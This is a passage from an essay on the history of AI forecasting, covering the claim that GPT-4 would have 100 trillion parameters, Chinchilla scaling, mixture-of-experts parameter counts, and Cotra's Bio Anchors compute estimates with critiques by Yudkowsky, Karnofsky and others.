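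The threshold for parameter counts came from the human brain. In a press release, the chip company Cerebras (2021) called parameters "synapse equivalents" and gave the brain about 100 trillion synapses, which is within the published range. By that measure, the largest models had 1% as many parameters as a brain has synapses. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* used scaling laws to convert future training budgets into parameter counts, and compared those with brain-equivalent capabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked in 2020 that, judging by GPT-3's progress, the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2⁴².

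### The claim about GPT-4

The claim that GPT-4 would have as many parameters as a brain has synapses came from Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," he told Will Knight for the August 2021 *Wired* article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. He added that it would not be ready for several years. Cerebras was announcing hardware that could run a network of 120 trillion parameters, so Feldman had a commercial interest in models of that size.

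Alberto Romero repeated the figure a month later under a headline that presented it as fact, and about 100,000 people read his article. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, pictures comparing GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4 spread on social media, and two of them drew five million views on Twitter. Romero later took part of the blame for this in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already denied the claim at an online meetup soon after Romero's article. He said that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI* based this on an attendee's summary, which was taken down at Altman's request. Futurism reported that in January 2023 he called the claim "complete bullshit".

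GPT-4 appeared two months later, and OpenAI has never published its size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates it at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. If that is right, Feldman's figure was about 56 times too high, and Altman's "not much larger" was an underestimate.

### Questions that resolved

Forecasting sites also asked about parameter counts, but secrecy made some questions impossible to settle. On Metaculus, the question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* resolved as ambiguous. The median forecast was 1.77 trillion, and half the forecasts lay between 1.68 and 1.85 trillion, a range so narrow that it almost certainly reflects leaks. On Manifold, a question about whether GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters was still open in May 2026, nine months after the model's release.

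Forecasters expected the latest version of Wu Dao, a Chinese model, to have 4.43 trillion parameters by the end of 2023, according to Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022). The actual figure was 1.75 trillion, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5.

Forecasters did better on training compute. The forecast for *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the result was 2.1 × 10²⁵. That error equals about four months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year.

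### Size against training data

The technical reason parameters failed as a unit is that they are only one of two factors in training compute. The other is the amount of text, measured in tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the model takes two of the six FLOP, and working back through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes the other four. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the training text.

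Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers more or less followed this advice. The largest dense model of 2021, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but it was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

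Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as many tokens. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

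"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower the rate gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate finishes falling just as the training text runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run and took some results partway through, when the rate was still high. This made training on less text look worse than it was, which distorted their estimate of the best balance between model size and data. Most of their models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

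DeepMind tested the new rule on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model. The rule implied that the same compute should go to a model about a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text. DeepMind built that model and named it Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
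| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, from memory) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

The formula is approximate, and DeepMind calculated the same compute budget for both models, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test questions, a problem Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged for some of the tests. They also made only this one full-scale comparison. Still, Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, and it beat MT-NLG, which had over seven times as many parameters, on most of the tests used for both.

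A forecaster who ranked these models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order. In 2021, 73 human forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla, a model less than half the size of GPT-3, exceeded that score 15 months early.

The correction also made a 100-trillion-parameter model far more expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should get 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. Carrying their trend one step further, 100 trillion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 60,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Under Kaplan's advice, scaling up from GPT-3 gives only about 2 × 10²⁷. (Both figures extrapolate enormously, since the largest of the 400 models had about 16 billion parameters.)

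### Total and active parameters

Most models with over a trillion parameters are mixture-of-experts models, for which this arithmetic needs a second parameter count. Dense models, such as GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are those used for a given token. Training compute depends on the active count, so a developer can add experts and multiply the total with little extra computation.

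*M6-10T* (2021) describes a model from a Chinese laboratory with 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, that was trained in ten days on 512 graphics chips. Even if every chip had been Nvidia's fastest at the time and had run at full speed throughout, training would have used less than half the compute used to train GPT-3.

In *BAGUALU*, Ma, He and Qiu (2022) trained models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a Chinese supercomputer with over 37 million processor cores. Their system, BaGuaLu, could handle 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. The work tested the machine's capacity and speed, and it produced no notable 174-trillion-parameter model. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, training a dense model of that size by Hoffmann's rule would take about 125,000 years.

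BaGuaLu probably also settled a forecasting question. In *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users for a probability, and they gave 90%. The question resolved as Yes in late March 2022, a week before the BaGuaLu team presented its work. Yet the probability that a 100-trillion-parameter model would exist by the end of 2025 was only 6% on a question listed beside Manifold's *How many parameters will the cutting edge foundation model have in 2030?* The two sites apparently used different definitions of a model. Metaculus' stricter question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), stood at 28% at one point and later at 15%, and no developer announced such a model by the deadline.

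The open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, show how far the counts have separated. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are Chinese laboratories.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020, not open) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
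| LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many total parameters as LLaMa but a thirteenth as many active parameters, and its training took less than a tenth of the compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed LLaMa on most benchmarks, so the model with more active parameters did not perform better either.

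Developers also trained all three open models on far more text than they would have under Hoffmann's rule. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users saves money by training a smaller model for longer.

### Why the largest models shrank

That saving helps explain why frontier models got smaller after GPT-4. Ege Erdil calculated that if growth had continued at the rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4, some models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion. He inferred these figures from how fast the companies served the models and how much they charged, and he thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

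Besides the cost of serving so many users and the switch to Hoffmann's rule, Erdil pointed to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small, because they write a lot of hidden text before answering, and a smaller model writes it faster and more cheaply.

He did not expect the shrinking to last. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. The companies' secrecy makes both forecasts hard to check. He also calculated that 2024 hardware could run a model with about 100 trillion parameters at roughly $3,000 per million output tokens, 50 times what OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion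 parameters that did more reasoning before answering.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly smaller models were catching up. They trained a family of reference models and worked out how many parameters one would need to match a given model's scores on five benchmarks. Dividing that by the model's real parameter count gives its capability density:

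capability density = parameters a reference model would need / actual parameters

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, in February 2024 MiniCPM matched a model released four months earlier while using only 35% as many parameters.

This growth can't hold for everything a model does. If it did, the roughly 13.6 doublings since GPT-4 came out would allow a model with about 140 million parameters, barely more than the first GPT had, to match GPT-4 with its 1.8 trillion. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and their benchmarks mostly covered coding, mathematics and reasoning.

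Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can teach a small model to reason but can't help it store an arbitrary date in less space. Earlier experiments had found that models store about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, so 140 million parameters could hold at most about 60 megabytes of facts. Li asked models of known size 1,400 questions, many extremely obscure. Scores rose steadily with the number of parameters. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size.

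For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted these scores better than active count. Parameters are therefore a reasonable unit for how many facts a model stores, which is close to what Turing was estimating when he counted bits.

Li also ran the method in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates could be about three times too high or too low, but several closed models are probably larger than the largest open one tested, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. This gives some support to Erdil's expectation of renewed growth.

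### Parameters and synapses

In a May 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Hinton said that brains have 100 trillion connections and large language models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

The models do store a great deal of knowledge, but they are also trained on far more language than any person could take in. Someone who listened to speech without a break for 30 years, at three tokens a second, would hear about three billion tokens. LLaMa was trained on 5,000 times as many. Most of a brain's synapses also serve other functions, such as seeing and controlling the body, so it isn't clear how many to compare with a language model's parameters.

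The best objection to treating a parameter as a synapse is that a synapse does more than multiply a signal by a fixed number. Its strength can change within milliseconds, and its effect depends on its position on the neuron and the activity of nearby synapses. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it. If it takes a network like that to reproduce each neuron, 100 trillion parameters may be too few to copy a brain.

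The figure of 100 trillion may also be too high. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, but the brain can't reuse a synapse in another place. It has to build similar circuits many times, for example to detect edges in each part of the visual field. Nobody knows how many synapses correspond to one parameter, and the ratio may differ from one ability to another.

### Too much size, too high a threshold

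Forecasters who expected models to reach the size of a brain quickly made a different mistake from those who thought AI would need to be that size. These are the dates when models would reach 100 trillion parameters under four assumptions about growth:

| Assumed growth | 100 trillion parameters by |
|---|---|
| Parameters grow as from GPT-1 to GPT-3, 39-fold a year | Early 2022 |
| Compute grows fivefold a year, spent as Kaplan advised | End of 2025 |
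| Parameters grow as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2.3-fold a year | End of 2027 |
| Compute grows fivefold a year, spent as Hoffmann advised | Start of 2030 |

The first two dates have passed without a working model anywhere near that size, apart from demonstrations like BaGuaLu, so those size forecasts were too early. Some people still expect a jump. The median forecast in Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) was about a quadrillion parameters before 2030, which only a model with a huge number of experts could plausibly reach.

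A threshold of 100 trillion parameters instead pushes the forecast date for human-level AI later. LLaMa, with 0.4% as many parameters, passed for a person in five-minute chats. If Chen, Belkin and colleagues were right in February 2026 that human-level AI had arrived, a forecaster who used Hoffmann's rule and waited for 100 trillion parameters would be about four years too late. If human-level AI arrives only after 2030, the threshold may turn out to be too low.

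Under Hoffmann's rule, training text has to grow in proportion to the parameter count, so an error in a parameter threshold is squared in the compute estimate. Setting the threshold 100 times too high makes the required compute 10,000 times too high, which delays the forecast date by nearly six years if compute grows fivefold a year.

Someone who believed both the claim about GPT-4 and the comparison with synapses would have expected a machine equal to a brain in 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did announce that year that AGI had arrived, but the models they discussed had at most a few per cent of the predicted parameters.

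## Training compute compared with biology, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used training compute instead of parameter counts to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as the Bio Anchors report, estimated the compute needed from six biological comparisons.

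Her forecast combines estimates of how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, how fast compute would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on one training run. The forecast date is when that spending would buy enough compute to train the model.

### The brain's speed

Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's study of how fast the brain computes. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. First, he counted the signals between neurons, which gave his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Second, he scaled up from programs that do the work of a small part of the brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Third, he considered how much information neurons can pass to one another. Fourth, he used physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes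 at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that the software might be very hard to create.

In the full study, on Open Philanthropy's website, Carlsmith noted that Cotra used his estimate to help estimate the cost of training, which was a different role from the one such estimates had in Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts.

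Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and a higher figure, 10¹⁶, for a transformative model, because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts. As a check, she compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. By her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing that clearly contradicted this.

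The check is hard to interpret. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander discussed her comparison of a honeybee with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, and asked whether the two were equally impressive at winning online games or at stinging people. Chess programmers could compare people and machines on the Elo scale, but no scale covers both bees and AlphaStar.

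### One human lifetime

The simplest anchor is the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity.

OpenAI used about a third of a lifetime's compute (10²⁴ FLOP) to train GPT-3 in 2020. Google's PaLM passed one lifetime in April 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 21 lifetimes. None of them brought economic growth near 30% a year, so 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough for transformative AI with the methods of the time. A forecaster who had used that threshold in mid-2020, with compute growing fivefold a year, would have expected transformative AI within nine months.

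Cotra thought the unadjusted lifetime figure was too low. Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets: GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar had played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also be born with abilities that a model has to learn, such as a sense of what faces look like. A brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, suggested that human artefacts are 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to make as natural ones. She multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, and got 10²⁷ FLOP.

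She then raised it again, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. Training AlphaStar had cost about $1 million, and she argued that if a somewhat more expensive model could transform the economy, some company would already have trained one and investors would have valued AI companies and their suppliers much more highly. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷.

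Share prices in 2020 turned out to be a poor guide, because investors clearly had not worked out how valuable large training runs would become. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was worth about $250 billion in July 2020 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025, though this rise doesn't prove that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough.

### Horizon length

Cotra put 65% of her probability on anchors that combine the brain's speed with the amount of experience neural networks need:

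training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP a model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of attempts needed to train it, where K is about 1,700. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. This is one word for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for a model that runs a company.

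Cotra applied the formula to a hypothetical model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed an hour of play per attempt and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained such a model. OpenAI later used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-4.

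For a transformative model, Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 170 times Erdil's estimate for GPT-4. She was most uncertain about the horizon length, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her three ranges were short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years). With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, multiplying the central values gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra instead combined whole ranges of values and got a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

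The case for long horizons rests on how efficiently people learn. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. She doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learns that well by hand, so training would have to find one, as evolution did. Evolution selected animals by whether they survived and reproduced, over generations that lasted months or years, so each attempt in training might have to last that long too.

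She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. A teacher can reward behaviour that pays off much later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A developer can train a model to reason in short steps and chain them together, which is roughly how today's reasoning models work. Short-range skill may also be enough. A game of the video game Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program had a horizon of only about two minutes and still beat human players.

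Training would probably mix tasks of many lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training goes to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to longer tasks, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years, which is about 150,000 times as long and raises the compute requirement by the same factor. Nobody in 2020 had data that could show which share was more realistic.

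### Genomes and worms

The genome anchor treats each of the 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of information in human DNA as a parameter. Evolution selected small genomes that build large brains, so perhaps researchers could also search for something small. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, this gives about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. If genome size were the right measure, training her video-game model should have cost only a few million dollars, but nobody had managed to train one. Alexander pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than the human genome.

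For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each about as complex as a nematode (a tiny worm) with 10⁴ FLOP/s:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

By this measure, AlphaStar's training run equals less than a second of evolution, so it should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. Since it played StarCraft well, researchers must be training models far more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra gave a 90% probability that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI. For the other 10%, she assumed that nobody would develop it this century.

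### From FLOP to a date

Better training methods had reduced the compute needed for image recognition 44-fold in seven years, halving it about every 16 months. Cotra expected the compute needed for transformative AI to fall more slowly, halving every two to three years. She estimated that one dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, although it had recently been falling more slowly. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until one run cost 1% of the economy's yearly output.

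The last column of this table shows when each median becomes affordable in a simplified version of her calculation. In this version, better methods halve the compute required every 2.5 years, and the US economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2035 |
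| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2058 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 |
| None of these | More than 10⁴¹ | 10% | Not this century |

Cotra also limited how far chips and methods could improve, which delays the date for the most demanding anchor. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts that anchor's 50% date at about 2090 and those of all the others at 2060 or earlier. Overall, she estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

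Alexander was uneasy that such different methods mostly gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Forecasters on Metaculus and many AI researchers also put human-level AI in that range. Much of the agreement among the anchors comes from how the calculation converts compute thresholds into dates. In the simplified version, raising the threshold a thousandfold delays the date by only 8 years while spending is growing quickly, and by 12 years afterwards. Anchors that differ by a factor of a million can therefore give dates only two decades apart.

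### Computation and watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the date AGI arrives depends on the available compute, how much people know about building minds, and a function that gives the compute needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available compute but know almost nothing about the function.

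Yudkowsky also attacked the comparison with the brain, writing that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He meant that someone who doesn't know how either the brain or the first human-level AI uses computation has no reason to expect the amounts to match. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently.

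Alexander illustrated the problem with a Victorian who wants to forecast space travel. The Moon travels through space, so this forecaster waits for ships as big as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and if length doubles every 18 years, spaceships arrive in 2052. (Alexander admits that he chose the numbers to get that year.)

Power consumption gives a good argument against using the brain as an anchor. Running one copy of LLaMa-3.1-405B at 50 tokens a second takes about a tenth of an Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly 70 watts. That is within a factor of four of the brain's power, while the model's computing speed is 25 times below Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. Watts are the closer match here, but a forecaster who relied on them would have expected human-level AI decades ago.

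Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against compute as a unit than against Cotra's use of biology to estimate how much compute a transformative model needs. Supplying a chip with more electricity doesn't make a model more capable, but more training compute usually does, and Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues measured how much it reduces a model's errors. Their evidence came from neural networks, so it would hold even if the brain worked in a completely different way. But their experiments couldn't establish how much compute a transformative model needs, and Cotra took that number from biology. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, her key assumption was that a model using about as much computation as a brain would probably be transformative.

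Compute can also replace some knowledge, whereas a ship's length can't replace knowledge of rocketry. In principle, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and better methods achieve the same result with less compute.

Yudkowsky replied that new methods do more than reduce the compute a task requires. He argued that if they only halved this requirement every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, scaled to any size, could compete with GPT-3.

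Another researcher, Mark Xu, answered that each method improves with compute only up to a point, and that new methods matter largely because they can make use of more. Chess is an example. Using Hippke's experiments, Christiano calculated that modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have made the win over 1,000 times cheaper. At the 2015 level of play, software mattered much more, because the old programs could not reach that level even on far faster machines. This is a problem for compute as a unit whatever rate of improvement the forecaster chooses, because a steady rate can describe how an ability comes to need less compute or money, but not how a new method produces an ability that older methods never had.

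Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, still thought compute deserved the most attention. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human work on AI had grown by only a few. He also thought researchers usually find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with.

### Too late, or thirty years away

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. Neurons are slow, so a brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes to recognise something. A chip can perform a billion a second, so it can do some tasks with far less computation. He added that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, and he expected future methods to learn less like evolution and more like a child. All this would lower the computation needed for a transformative model, which Cotra had assumed was ten times a brain's. LLaMa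 supports his view to some extent, since it does a wide range of useful work at 1/250 of her figure, though it hasn't transformed the economy.

His expectations for existing methods were less accurate. He suspected that enlarging the GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. Models descended from that design have since far surpassed GPT-3, although developers have also added new kinds of training. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with being right in most such disputes but no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

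Yudkowsky's last complaint was that Cotra's median, 32 years away, fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every AI forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts. After he removed those for dates after 2100, the median was 25 years away, so the rule is roughly right for the rest. This pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer looks respectable, but it doesn't show which of Cotra's inputs is wrong.

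### A soft upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that critics had misunderstood the report's purpose. He reasoned that by the time developers can afford to train a transformative model by one very expensive route, somebody will probably have found either that route or a cheaper one. The forecast date is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning that transformative AI could easily come earlier but probably won't come much later.

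Someone who thought in 2020 that transformative AI was centuries away, or impossible, had good reason to reconsider if a known method might produce it by about 2050. But a bound of this kind is little help in estimating how much earlier transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, while he knew several people who had used the same analysis and expected it within 15 years.

The bound also holds only if the high-compute route works. Yudkowsky thought it would probably fail, because more training might never turn a GPT-style model into a human-level mind. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Cotra gave an 80% chance that her long-horizon anchor, or something needing less compute, would be enough with the methods of 2020.

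Karnofsky's defence doesn't justify every error. Cotra saw reasons to treat her result as an upper bound, but she also thought that data, testing and regulation might cause delays, and in the end she treated it as a rough central estimate. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, her result will have been correct as an upper bound but about 20 years too late as a central estimate.

A commenter on *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same* took a similar middle position, calling biological anchors a pretty good guide to progress so far. But the commenter thought they could predict the arrival of AI to within ten years at best, which makes them less useful as its arrival gets closer.

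### The numbers that move the date

Other critics accepted the method and disputed its inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the result hangs on only a few of the model's many parameters. Epoch AI's researchers made a related complaint in *Direct Approach*, where they wrote that Cotra's model had so many free variables that its range of answers was very broad. Changing one input at a time in the simplified calculation, starting from the medium-horizon date of 2044, gives these results:

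| Change | New date |
|---|---|
| Brain speed of 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ | 2034 |
| Brain speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2058 |
| Horizon 1,000 times shorter | 2036 |
| Horizon 1,000 times longer | 2056 |
| Better methods halve the requirement every 16 months | 2039 |
| Price of compute halves every 3.5 years | 2048 |
| Spending stops at 0.1% of the economy | 2048 |

The evidence here supports Nostalgebraist's point. Varying either brain speed or horizon length across its plausible range moves the forecast date by 20 years or more, while each of the other changes moves it by about 5. Brain speed has such a large effect because it enters the formula twice. A faster brain implies a model that does more computation per second and has more parameters, and a model with more parameters needs more training. A hundredfold error in brain speed therefore produces a 4,000-fold error in training compute.

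When Alexander changed several inputs at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight and assumed faster improvement in methods, which bring the date closer, but he also assumed slower growth in spending and hardware. His changes partly cancelled out, so the small shift doesn't mean the forecast is robust.

Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework with a much lower compute requirement and got dates in the 2020s. The simplified calculation gives a date before 2030 only if the threshold is about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 200,000 times lower than the medium-horizon median.

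Such low thresholds arguably deserved more weight than Cotra gave them. A forecaster who trusted only the evolution anchor, and only as a rough maximum, might spread 85% of the probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹. Each order of magnitude would get 5%, so thresholds up to 10²⁹ would get 25%. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, though her short-horizon anchor also covers part of that range.

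In August 2022 Cotra, still using training compute as her unit, moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. She was now forecasting a less demanding milestone, AI that could automate most scientific research, and she had become more optimistic about training with short horizons. Switching from a medium to a short horizon in the simplified calculation moves the date nine years earlier, which is most of her revision.

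## Correcting training compute for better algorithms, 2022 to 2026

Cotra allowed for better methods by shrinking her compute thresholds over time. Most later forecasters make the same correction from the other side, by increasing the supply of compute instead. They call the result effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain since a base year

Open Philanthropy's summary of a later model, by Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as ten did in 2020. A 2025 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then count as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. A tenfold gain over five years is equivalent to 58% growth a year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 6.3-fold a year.

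### Measuring the gain

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new models to the same standard and count the FLOP. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition. They took six models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. AlexNet needed 44 times as much compute as the 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, and Cotra started from this 44-fold saving. They found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

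Cotra had reasons to expect slower progress than that. In the passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she reasoned that large groups of researchers had been competing directly on narrow, well-defined tests like this one, but nobody could directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model, because no such model existed. Progress would have to come as a by-product of work on other tasks, and it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which amounts to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on the other three.

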